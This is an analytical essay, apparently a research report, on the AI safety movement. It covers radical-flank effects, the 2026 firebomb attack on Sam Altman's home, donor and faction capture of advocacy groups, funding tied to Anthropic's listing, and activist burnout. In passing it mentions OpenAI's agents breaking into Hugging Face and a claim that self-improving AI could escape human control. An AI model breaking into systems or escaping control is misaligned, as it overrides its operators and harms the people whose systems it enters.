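The M25 survey and the experiments by Simpson and colleagues cannot show how serious violence affects moderates, because the motorway protesters were nonviolent and the invented activists at most threw stones and bottles at cars or advocated violence. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) tested violence closer to that level. In its first experiment, 485 British participants read about two groups protesting against a university's decision to offer less sustainable food. Support for the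 peaceful group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the smaller group harassed people and injured a security guard, compared with 3.36 when both groups were peaceful. That difference of half a standard deviation is much larger than in the earlier experiments.

The second experiment asked 455 Americans about two groups opposed to fracking. Support for the peaceful group was 3.83 when the other group rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property, compared with 3.56 when both groups were peaceful. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Only participants already sympathetic to environmentalism clearly supported the peaceful group more when the other group rioted.

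Real violence seems to harm a movement more than violence in an invented newspaper article does. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that violent protests against racism led more white Americans to vote Republican, that a riot in Barcelona reduced support for the anti-austerity movement, and that Green parties lost votes near places where activists had committed sabotage. In at least one exception, conservatives who lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 appeared more supportive of the movement's main policy goals afterward.

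One likely reason for the difference is that the experiments told participants exactly which group had done what. In the fracking experiment, the article explained that the two groups had split over tactics. People hear about a real riot from politicians and reporters, some of whom want to blame the whole movement.

Researchers also disagree about whether extreme protest harms the cause itself. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes such as animal rights. But Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two later studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which blockades and spray-painting hurt the activists' image without reducing support for the wider climate movement. None of this research examined reactions to an attempted killing.

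### The threat to OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

Most radical action over AI has been nonviolent. In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore.

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 over a threat. A few days later, Transformer reported that the threat had purportedly come from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, though the details were still unclear. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

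Five months later, at about four in the morning on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the authorities allege that he had traveled to California to kill Altman.

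Within two days, police arrested two more people over a shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama had written online about the risk of human extinction. On PauseAI's server he called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a crusade against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. PauseAI responded that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

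He has pleaded not guilty. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges, which include attempted murder and attempted arson, carry sentences from 19 years to life. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, lists two federal charges against him, damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

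In June, San Francisco police were looking for a young woman who had called the suspect's hotel two days before the OpenAI firebomb attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and nothing made public connects any conspiracy to an AI safety group.

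On July 8, the court heard that Moreno-Gama had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants with a mental illness receive treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyer said that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack, but that the defense was not seeking diversion for now. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to consider whether there was enough evidence for a trial. At that stage no court had ruled on his guilt, motive or state of mind, so it is too early to say that AI safety arguments made him violent, or that illness alone did.

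### Radicals inside a moderate group

In the experiments, the radicals and moderates always belonged to separate groups. A moderate group can hardly look better by comparison with its own radical member or employee, so it can expect the harm without the benefit.

The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, soon after hiring him. According to Transformer, Sherman had said on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by going to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". The center said the connotations of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public, once it understood the danger, would reasonably want AI development shut down.

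The center's spokesman had not attacked anyone, and the center lost someone used to speaking to people with no technical background. But it had little choice, because an organization that advises officials can't employ a public spokesman who has talked about burning down laboratories, even if he meant it figuratively.

PauseAI's connection to Moreno-Gama was much weaker. It had not hired him or asked him to speak for it, and it forbids members from doing anything illegal. But his messages were still on PauseAI's public server, so reporters had an obvious link to write about. A selective fellowship runs less risk of this because few strangers can post in a forum that carries its name.

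### Whether people can tell the groups apart

Seven months before the attack, Leicht warned that people would blame everyone in AI safety for a popular movement's worst excesses. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees a clear difference between them, but he doubts the public would see one here. Few people know the field's arguments or organizations, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about it. Well-funded opponents would also exploit any misstep, and they could point to donors that activists and policy groups share. Leicht cites as a precedent Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor to effective altruism who was convicted of fraud in 2023. He thinks Bankman-Fried's downfall hurt AI safety badly, although it received less coverage than visible protests tend to get.

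Social Change Lab's own caveats support part of this argument. The group suggests that moderates may benefit most in large movements, where people can easily distinguish them from radicals. Half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway protests, and no AI safety group is nearly as well known. Akshyae Singh told Transformer that most of the public's response to the field is "Who are you guys?" Voters who have never heard of PauseAI are unlikely to know how it differs from Stop AI.

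But people can't blame an organization they have never heard of, so few voters could blame MATS for a firebombing. Officials and journalists know more of these organizations, but they can also find out fairly easily which ones had nothing to do with an attack. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for groups that people know well enough to blame but not well enough to understand their views. PauseAI and the Center for AI Safety are probably both in that position.

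No pollster seems to have asked the public about AI safety groups both before and after the April attack. An NBC News poll that Transformer cited soon afterward found that American voters felt more negative about AI than about ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, but that result doesn't measure opinion of AI's critics.

The attack does not seem to have badly discredited AI safety. In June, Trump asked companies to show the government new models before release. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI in September, and Britain's prime minister put AI safety on the G20 agenda in November. If the attack had done serious damage, officials would probably have kept their distance and fewer people would have joined AI safety campaigns. New models, cyberattacks and other causes also contributed to these events and may have hidden some harm from the attack, but the harm was not enough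 to prevent them.

Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates who publicly separate themselves from radicals may gain more from the contrast. PauseAI's quick condemnation of the attack was therefore sensible as well as right. Leicht goes further and advises donors and policy groups to stay away from movement-building. That would protect their reputations better, but it would leave the new groups with less money and fewer experienced people to keep them disciplined.

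### The argument for a peaceful outlet

Against this kind of caution, Transformer argues that angry people will act whether or not AI safety organizes them, and that political work gives them something better to do than commit violence. Many of the people who celebrated the attack online had no apparent connection to AI safety. Some asked where they could contribute to the suspect's bail. Similar crowds had made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

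Transformer also points out that climate activists have warned of disaster for decades without provoking the violence one might expect against oil executives. Some have committed sabotage. Two activists who confessed in 2017 to damaging the Dakota Access oil pipeline, for example, attacked machinery rather than people. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because responsibility for climate change is spread across many companies and countries, while AI campaigners often blame a few executives by name and may believe they have only a few years left.

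Moreno-Gama's case does not support the argument that peaceful groups keep people from violence by giving them an outlet. He had access to such a group for about two years, and his lawyer said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). If the charges are true, that outlet did not keep him from violence. However, nobody can count the people who might have become violent without one.

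The benefit could be small. Suppose that a tenth of the people who are badly frightened of AI join a peaceful group, and that joining halves a person's chance of turning violent. (Both numbers are guesses.) The expected number of attacks would fall by 5 percent. If the group's warnings frightened 6 percent more people, that benefit would disappear. Attacks are so rare that nobody could detect such a small rise or fall, so the argument for an outlet is plausible but very hard to test.

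The kind of outlet probably matters as well. Moreno-Gama's 34 messages averaged about one every three weeks, so PauseAI's moderators had little chance to notice a change in him. Volunteers who meet in person every week would be more likely to see that someone was becoming ill or desperate, and could try to get him help.

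## How companies, donors and factions capture organizations

Even a group whose volunteers are peaceful and accurate may come to serve someone else's purposes. Capture is a lasting shift of an organization's aims toward those of a company, donor, faction or ally. People also use the word for any change they dislike, so a fairer test is whether the organization would have made the same change without the outsider's money, jobs or votes. Observers can rarely be sure, because an organization may behave the same way whether it was captured or persuaded.

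### Four routes to capture

An AI company can soften criticism without paying its critics. A researcher who hopes to work there or needs early access to its models has a reason to word a criticism gently or leave it out. The professional field is most vulnerable to this pressure because its members want both the jobs and the access, which a PauseAI volunteer who teaches geography doesn't need.

Donors can influence any organization that needs money, but staff-run advocacy groups have the least protection because they collect no dues and have no members with the power to object. Donors seldom need to give orders, because staff learn what a donor likes and write proposals to match. Groups with other ideas stay small.

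A faction can take over an organization from inside only where members choose the leaders, so this is mainly a danger to membership organizations. The faction's supporters can join, vote together and win without breaking any rule.

Small membership groups are the most vulnerable to absorption by a larger ally. In a coalition with unions or churches, the partner with the most members and staff usually decides what everyone campaigns for. The small group keeps its name, but its volunteers spend their time on the larger partner's demands.

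### Gas money and a board election at the Sierra Club

The Sierra Club relies on volunteers for its local standing, but its national leaders have needed large donors. Between 2007 and 2010 the club accepted about $26 million from the natural gas industry, mostly from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy, and his company. The money paid for a campaign against coal plants. Gas competes with coal, so for a while the donor and the club had the same goal. But Carl Pope, who ran the club, also promoted gas as a cleaner fuel while volunteers in New York and Pennsylvania were fighting gas drilling near their homes. Pope's successor, Michael Brune, ended the donations in 2010 and turned down a further $30 million. Most members learned of the money only in 2012, when Time reported it, so although they had elected the club's board throughout, they had little chance to vote against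 accepting it.

A faction can also try to take over an organization through its elections. Sierra Club members elect five of the club's fifteen directors each year. In 2004, members who wanted the club to support lower immigration, arguing that population growth harms the environment, backed three candidates for the board, including Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado. Paul Watson, a director who sided with them, had said in 2003 that they were three seats short of control. Outside groups opposed to immigration urged their supporters to join the club in time to vote, and opponents publicized the plan. About 170,000 people voted, more than a fifth of the membership and well above the usual turnout, and all three candidates lost heavily.

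Turnout mattered because it affected how large a faction had to be to win. If everyone in a faction votes, along with a share t of the other members, the faction wins a majority of the votes once it makes up more than t/(1 + t) of the membership. In a club of 750,000, a faction needs about 9 percent of the membership, or 68,000 people, if a tenth of the others vote. If 22 percent of the others vote, it needs 18 percent, or 135,000. In a local chapter of 100 members, where 30 percent of the others usually vote, a bloc of 24 would win.

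A donor also had a part in the immigration dispute. David Gelbaum, an investor who gave the club more than $100 million, told the Los Angeles Times in 2004 that he had warned Pope in the mid-1990s that the club would never get a dollar from him if it came out against immigration. The board adopted a neutral position in 1996, and members upheld it in a 1998 ballot. The members' vote makes it hard to say that Gelbaum decided the matter, though his warning surely gave the club a financial reason not to oppose immigration.

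More recently, critics have accused the club of letting other progressive causes take over from its own. It took up racial justice, labor rights and immigrant rights during Trump's first term, and staff and volunteers quarreled over how much weight to give them. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the club had lost 60 percent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. The quarrels probably drove some people away. But most of the four million were supporters rather than dues-paying members, many of them had signed up in alarm at Trump, and such lists shrink when the alarm fades. "Capture" may also be the wrong word, because the club's own leaders believed in the wider aims.

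### Patients' groups and the NAACP

Patient organizations commonly take money from companies. In a New England Journal of Medicine study, McCoy and colleagues (2017) examined 104 American patient organizations with annual revenue of at least $7.5 million. At least 83 percent took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies, and at least 39 percent had a current or former industry executive on the board. The true shares may be higher, because many groups disclosed little.

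These numbers measure the opportunity for capture, not capture itself. A diabetes charity and an insulin maker both want more diabetes research, but their interests conflict over prices. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2017) looked for such a conflict in organizations' comments on a federal guideline that advised doctors to be more cautious with opioids. Groups with money from opioid makers were more likely to oppose the guideline than groups with no industry money. The companies may have funded groups that already agreed with them. In that case, the money wouldn't have changed the groups' positions, but the companies would still have paid to amplify one side of the debate.

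A donor with no commercial interest can also change an organization's direction. Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, studied the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, which in the early 1920s worked mainly against lynching and mob violence. It sought money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation. Francis argues that the fund's directors cared more about labor and education, and that the NAACP moved toward a legal campaign centered on schools to suit them. In 1930 the fund approved $100,000 for this campaign, though it paid only part of it. The campaign eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools.

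The legal historian John Fabian Witt, in a published exchange with Francis, objected that the NAACP's leaders had strategic reasons of their own. One of them, James Weldon Johnson, sat on the fund's board, so influence ran in both directions. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal law against lynching through the 1930s. Francis is therefore more convincing about which work got lawyers and money than about what the leaders believed. Her case resembles AI safety more than the drug company cases do, because AI safety's largest donor shares the field's aims but still affects which of those aims anyone has the staff to pursue.

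### Who pays for AI safety work

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that nearly $490 million of the roughly $840 million Coefficient gave in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly to AI safety.

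Very few people decide where such money goes. Hazell (2026) guesses in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $500 million, each would direct an average of $8 million to $17 million a year. If a handful of them dislike an idea, it may not get funding from anyone.

Even the advice on becoming a grantmaker comes from inside this circle. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by the careers service 80,000 Hours, discloses at the start that Coefficient Giving is the service's primary funder and the writer's former employer. Coefficient also tells other donors that it sometimes finds outstanding grants that Good Ventures chooses not to make. It presents this as an opportunity for those donors, and it is one, but it also means that the preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures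 limit what gets funded in much of the field.

Little of this is capture in the sense of a donor changing an organization's aims, because Coefficient and its grantees mostly agreed from the start. The more likely harm is an imbalance between research and advocacy. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities, reports quick estimates that efforts to get safety policies adopted receive less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites a count of three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Donors can have good reasons to favor research, since it is easier to judge and American law limits how much charities may spend on lobbying. But Francis's account suggests the imbalance also arises because organizations do more of what their donor finds easy to approve.

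Jacobin goes further and describes AI safety funding as a way to spread money around a self-selecting community. Its evidence that the community is insular is fair, but it is less convincing when it treats Anthropic's huge market value as proof that AI safety has plenty of money. Investors bought Anthropic shares because they expect the company to sell AI, and only a small part of what they paid will go toward making AI safe.

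### Jobs, shares and the stock market listing

Moskovitz, the field's largest donor, was also one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. His willingness to say so in the week of Anthropic's listing suggests that the investment hasn't captured him. But the couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who controls the shares or which organizations the proceeds will fund.

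People have also moved between the funder and the company. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in early 2025. Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent nearly seven years at the foundation, where he led research on how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, and he left to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. He discloses in the post that he showed it to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. Perhaps neither asked for changes, but a writer who expects such a review probably writes with the reviewers in mind.

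Companies have sometimes used contracts to keep former employees from criticizing them. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Anthropic later acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar promises and released people from them.

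Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026, greatly increased the sums involved. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the most any company has raised by going public. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) adds that the company matched early employees' donations three to one, and that about half of its staff take part in donation matching. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) notes that Berger's projection depends on OpenAI listing too. If 1 percent of the $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, nearly as much as Coefficient gave to all long-term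 risks in 2025.

Having thousands of new donors would normally make organizations more independent, because no single donor could threaten them. These donors, however, own the same shares. Suppose a group has n equally generous donors. Each one's gift varies from year to year with standard deviation σ, and any two donors' gifts have a correlation of ρ. The average gift then varies with standard deviation

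σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If a group has 2,500 donors (about half of Anthropic's staff) and their donations are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the average donation is 0.02σ, where σ is the standard deviation for one donor. The group can then count on a steady income. If the correlation is 0.9 (a guess), the standard deviation is 0.95σ, and the 2,500 donors are almost as unreliable as one. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's value closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day and slipped toward $1 trillion within ten days. A nonprofit that depends on Anthropic's staff would have been affected by that fall, whatever its view of the company.

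Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on those companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient and helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's work is good evidence that a group with this funding can examine an AI company. An investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test, because Coefficient's main donor invested in Anthropic and fell out with OpenAI's leaders years ago.

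Nonprofits are already planning for the money, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, an Associated Press story. A group that hires in anticipation of a donation starts to care about the donor's share price before it receives any money. Anthropic has also promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund, which would be worth $50 billion even at a valuation of $1 trillion. But the company says that its safety research will mostly stay in-house and that it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The limit on political spending keeps the fund from buying political influence directly, but it also means the fund wouldn't ease the shortage of money for advocacy that Dickens describes.

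### The statement against Anthropic

On the day of the listing, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The two complaints need different remedies. Shares, salaries and marriages tie the movement to the industry, and better rules could loosen some of those ties. But a philosopher with no shares may believe that AI could be a worthy successor to humanity, and rules about money would not change that. New leaders would also need donors, and much of the new money will come from people who worked at AI companies.

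The Center for AI Safety had organized a more direct attack the day before. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

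*'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) gives the center's charges in more detail. The center says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Anthropic had made those commitments voluntarily, and dropping them did weaken its policy. The center also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The statement itself is vaguer, saying that the company "lobbied for self-serving regulation". People who want stricter laws can sign that sentence, and so can Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible and thinks there is already too much regulation. The alliance's breadth probably made its statement less clear about whether AI needs stricter laws, the question that matters most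 to legislators.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and rivals compete to match it. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The spokesperson didn't mention the pause commitments in that answer, but the same reasoning could cover them, since a company that stops alone may lose its influence over the others. However, this reasoning could justify almost any step that keeps Anthropic in front. Three former employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 employees, has at times struggled to maintain its safety culture as it grew.

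The critics also have ties to AI companies and donors. Igor Babuschkin, a prominent signer, co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, became an adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. The center has also received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. These ties don't make the center's charges false, and the Open Philanthropy funding counts in the center's favor, because the center criticized a company in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested.

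The list of signers is weak evidence of what the rest of the professional field thinks. It includes the leaders of PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI. None of the prominent signers shown on the site works at Coefficient Giving, MATS, BlueDot or Redwood. Staff there may think the statement is unfair, prefer to argue with Anthropic in private, or be concerned about their grants and their fellows' job prospects. Outsiders can't tell from their silence which of these reasons apply. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed", so the disagreement among professionals must be wider than their public statements suggest.

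### Poor groups and attractive causes

PauseAI is independent of AI companies partly because it has had few large gifts to lose. But its small budget also makes it cheap to influence. In its first three years, a single donor could have matched its average annual spending with $200,000, which many of Anthropic's early employees could easily afford. A group that needs the money to keep its only paid organizers would find it very hard to refuse a donor's conditions.

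Leicht worries more about capture by other causes than by donors. He points out that people distrust AI for many reasons, including jobs, inequality, the environment and dislike of large technology companies. A movement for AI safety would have to recruit these people, since the arguments about losing control of AI have not attracted a mass following by themselves. Their causes have clearer demands and more visible results than AI safety does. Useful AI policy keeps changing, so the leaders would often struggle to say what members should do next, and members would then turn to those other causes. Leicht expects the populist mood before the 2028 American election to speed this up.

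His prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. Humans First changed its political identity within weeks, but its leaders chose to do so and were not forced by a faction of members. PauseAI has kept the same central demand since 2023. Its members' limited voting power also protects it from the kind of takeover that threatened the Sierra Club, but it would leave members with few ways to resist if a donor gained control of the board.

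Leicht prefers narrow organizations that speak for one group or issue. His model is Encode, which paired its identity as a youth organization with legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also suggests groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Such groups are harder to divert because their members know exactly what they joined for. They would make useful allies, but few of their members would have joined to prevent human extinction, so someone else would still have to organize people around that goal.

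### When support looks manufactured

Leicht also warns about how officials interpret protests. A legislator who sees 5,000 people campaigning against AI cares less about their votes than about the sign that many more voters feel the same way. If she learns that a foundation paid to bring them together, the protest becomes much weaker evidence of what other voters think.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that voters in her state care strongly about AI (all numbers here are invented). A protest will start without outside help 60 percent of the time if they do and 20 percent of the time if they don't. When she sees a protest, she should raise her estimate to 75 percent. Now suppose that funders would organize a protest half of the time when none had started by itself. She would then see one 80 percent of the time if voters cared and 60 percent of the time if they didn't,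 so a protest should raise her estimate only to 57 percent. People who would have marched anyway lose influence, because she can't tell their protest from one that funders organized.

Leicht thinks this nearly happened in 2025, when the Senate voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. In his view, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured if PauseAI's part in it hadn't been so much smaller than Steve Bannon's. He also says senior American officials already follow closely who funds AI safety and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the main funders.

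Later evidence is mixed. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics call the attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. The attacks confirm that opponents will use the field's funding against it, but they targeted a network of donors and professionals, so avoiding popular movements would not have prevented them. Dickens reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support, but officials may still discount the people campaigning for a cause even as voters warm to it.

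Organizers can reduce the suspicion by relying on support that is hard to buy. A foundation can rent buses and print placards, but it would struggle to produce a hundred constituents who pay dues, meet every month and explain their own reasons to a legislator. Funders could pay for training and meeting rooms and let the members choose the protests.

### Alliances that call themselves pro-human

AI safety groups have joined two broad alliances under the name "pro-human", and each carries a different risk of absorbing them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has endorsers ranging from the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies to Progressive Democrats of America and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation. Endorsing a text takes little staff time and each organization then returns to its own work, so PauseAI gains respectable co-signers and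 gives up almost nothing.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a standing organization with a chief executive, an executive director and more than fifty member organizations. Its steering committee consists of the research institute Mila, the philanthropic investor Omidyar, the firm Ergo Impact, the Future of Life Institute, and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded. None of the five is a membership organization. The coalition's projects cover policy coordination, the design of a "pro-human AI stack", cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, campaign messages, and markets for better AI. None of these projects aims to stop or pause anything, and one involves building AI systems. They may all be useful, and one committee member has long warned about extinction, but a group that wants a pause could work on this program for years without bringing its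 own demand any closer.

A small group can join such a coalition more safely if it decides beforehand what would make it leave. It could, for example, refuse to support any bill that blocks stricter rules on advanced AI. The larger partners would then know that they would lose its support if they ignored it, and its members could check whether their leaders kept their word.

### What protects an organization

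Limits on how much an organization can take from one donor address the influence of money most directly. An organization that takes no more than a tenth of its budget from any one source can lose a donor without closing, but it needs at least ten donors. PauseAI wants to raise $1 million a year. To raise that from dues alone, at the Sierra Club's 2003 rate of $39, it would need more than 25,000 paying members, and its French chapter has a little over a hundred. A strict limit would therefore keep most AI safety groups small for years. Limits should also treat donors as one source if their wealth comes from the same company. Otherwise, fifty Anthropic employees would count as fifty independent donors.

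A simpler option is to refuse money from AI companies. PauseAI would lose almost nothing by doing so, but research groups would lose a lot, because they need free computing power and access to unreleased models, which a membership drive could not replace.

Disclosure takes little effort, and other safeguards depend on it, as the Sierra Club's members discovered. By itself, it does less than people hope. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, then its executive director, and that he was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. The disclosure did not prevent the grant. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers helped people guess the value of coins in a jar. Advisers who were paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who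 were paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their interest was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not correct for this nearly enough.

Votes by members guard against captured leaders but give factions a way to take control. A waiting period before new members can vote would stop people from joining just for one election. If changing the central aim required two-thirds of the vote, a faction would need more than 2t/(1 + 2t) of the membership, where t is the share of other members who vote. In the chapter of 100 where 30 percent of the others vote, it would need 38 people rather than 24. PauseAI could give its members a vote of this kind on its central demand and on removing the board, while leaving ordinary decisions to its staff.

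Recusal, in which people with a personal interest stay out of a decision, suits the professional field best. A grantmaker whose husband works at Anthropic can leave the room when colleagues discuss a grant to investigate Anthropic. She can't do so for every grant that might affect the company, because that would cover most of her job. With only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world, there may also be nobody without ties to take her place. A donor can't stay out of decisions about his own fortune, but he can pay investigators several years in advance, with no right to take the money back, so that they can publish an unwelcome finding without risking next year's salaries.

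## Burnout and dropout among professionals and volunteers

People who care about AI safety may still leave it because they can't count on next year's salary. People with secure jobs may leave because they are worn out, and unpaid volunteers may leave too. Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of failure that builds up under lasting strain. It often leads people to quit, but people also quit for other reasons, and the remedies differ. For example, a few months' rest may bring back an exhausted organizer but won't bring back one who has decided that protests don't work.

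### How burnout develops

The body reacts to danger with a burst of energy, which does little harm if the person can then fight or escape. In *How do we keep going?*, a review of psychological and activist writing on burnout, Cox (2011) explains that the damage comes from dangers that allow neither and last for months. In one common account of burnout, the person starts by trying to prove herself. She works harder and neglects her own needs, then drops friends and hobbies, becomes cynical or aggressive, and withdraws. By the end she feels empty or depressed.

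The usual measure of burnout is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that the psychologists Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. It scores exhaustion, cynicism and a person's sense of achievement separately. The Community Insights Group's *Person Dimension* (2026) describes a much shorter version with one statement for each, such as "My work is breaking me down" for exhaustion.

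Researchers don't agree on how high scores must be to count as burnout. Rotenstein and colleagues (2018) reviewed 182 studies of doctors for the Journal of the American Medical Association and found at least 142 definitions. Estimates of the share of doctors with burnout ranged from zero to 80.5 percent. A burnout rate for activists is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the study used.

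The third score, which measures sense of achievement, is especially hard to interpret in AI safety. A nurse who feels she achieves nothing is probably wrong, since her patients get better, but a researcher or campaigner who feels the same about AI risk may be right. Rest could relieve the researcher's or campaigner's exhaustion without changing that judgment.

### Leaving without burning out

In 1985 more than 3.7 million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against American cruise missiles, but the government agreed to take them anyway. According to *Disengaging from political activism* (Simiti, 2024), a review of research on why activists leave, the Dutch social psychologist Bert Klandermans sorted the movement's activists during its decline into persisters, who stayed; shifters, who moved to other causes; and terminators, who gave up activism.

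In his explanation, people begin to think of leaving when the work no longer gives them enough and their commitment is weakening. Some event then determines whether they leave. Commitment can come from affection for the group, a sense of duty, or what a person would lose by leaving, and one of these can make up for a decline in another. A Dutch activist who no longer believed the missiles could be stopped might have stayed for her friends until they left. Simiti cites research showing that people are more likely to drop out after others do, particularly if those others were friends.

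Some people who leave an AI safety job keep working on AI safety elsewhere, which complicates counts of how many people the field loses. Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of safety work, that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development, and that he was taking a break. He later became an independent critic of the AI companies, so he left OpenAI without leaving AI safety. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, and said he might study poetry. His reasons sound more like disagreement than exhaustion, but a resignation letter is weak evidence for telling the two apart.

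People also leave because they have a child, change jobs or move. Findings differ on how much such changes matter, and Simiti points out that some activists stay active through all of them. A membership organization can often get these people back a few years later. A researcher who stops for two years has more trouble returning, because the models she studied are obsolete and fellowships can choose from newer applicants.

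### What activists say wore them out

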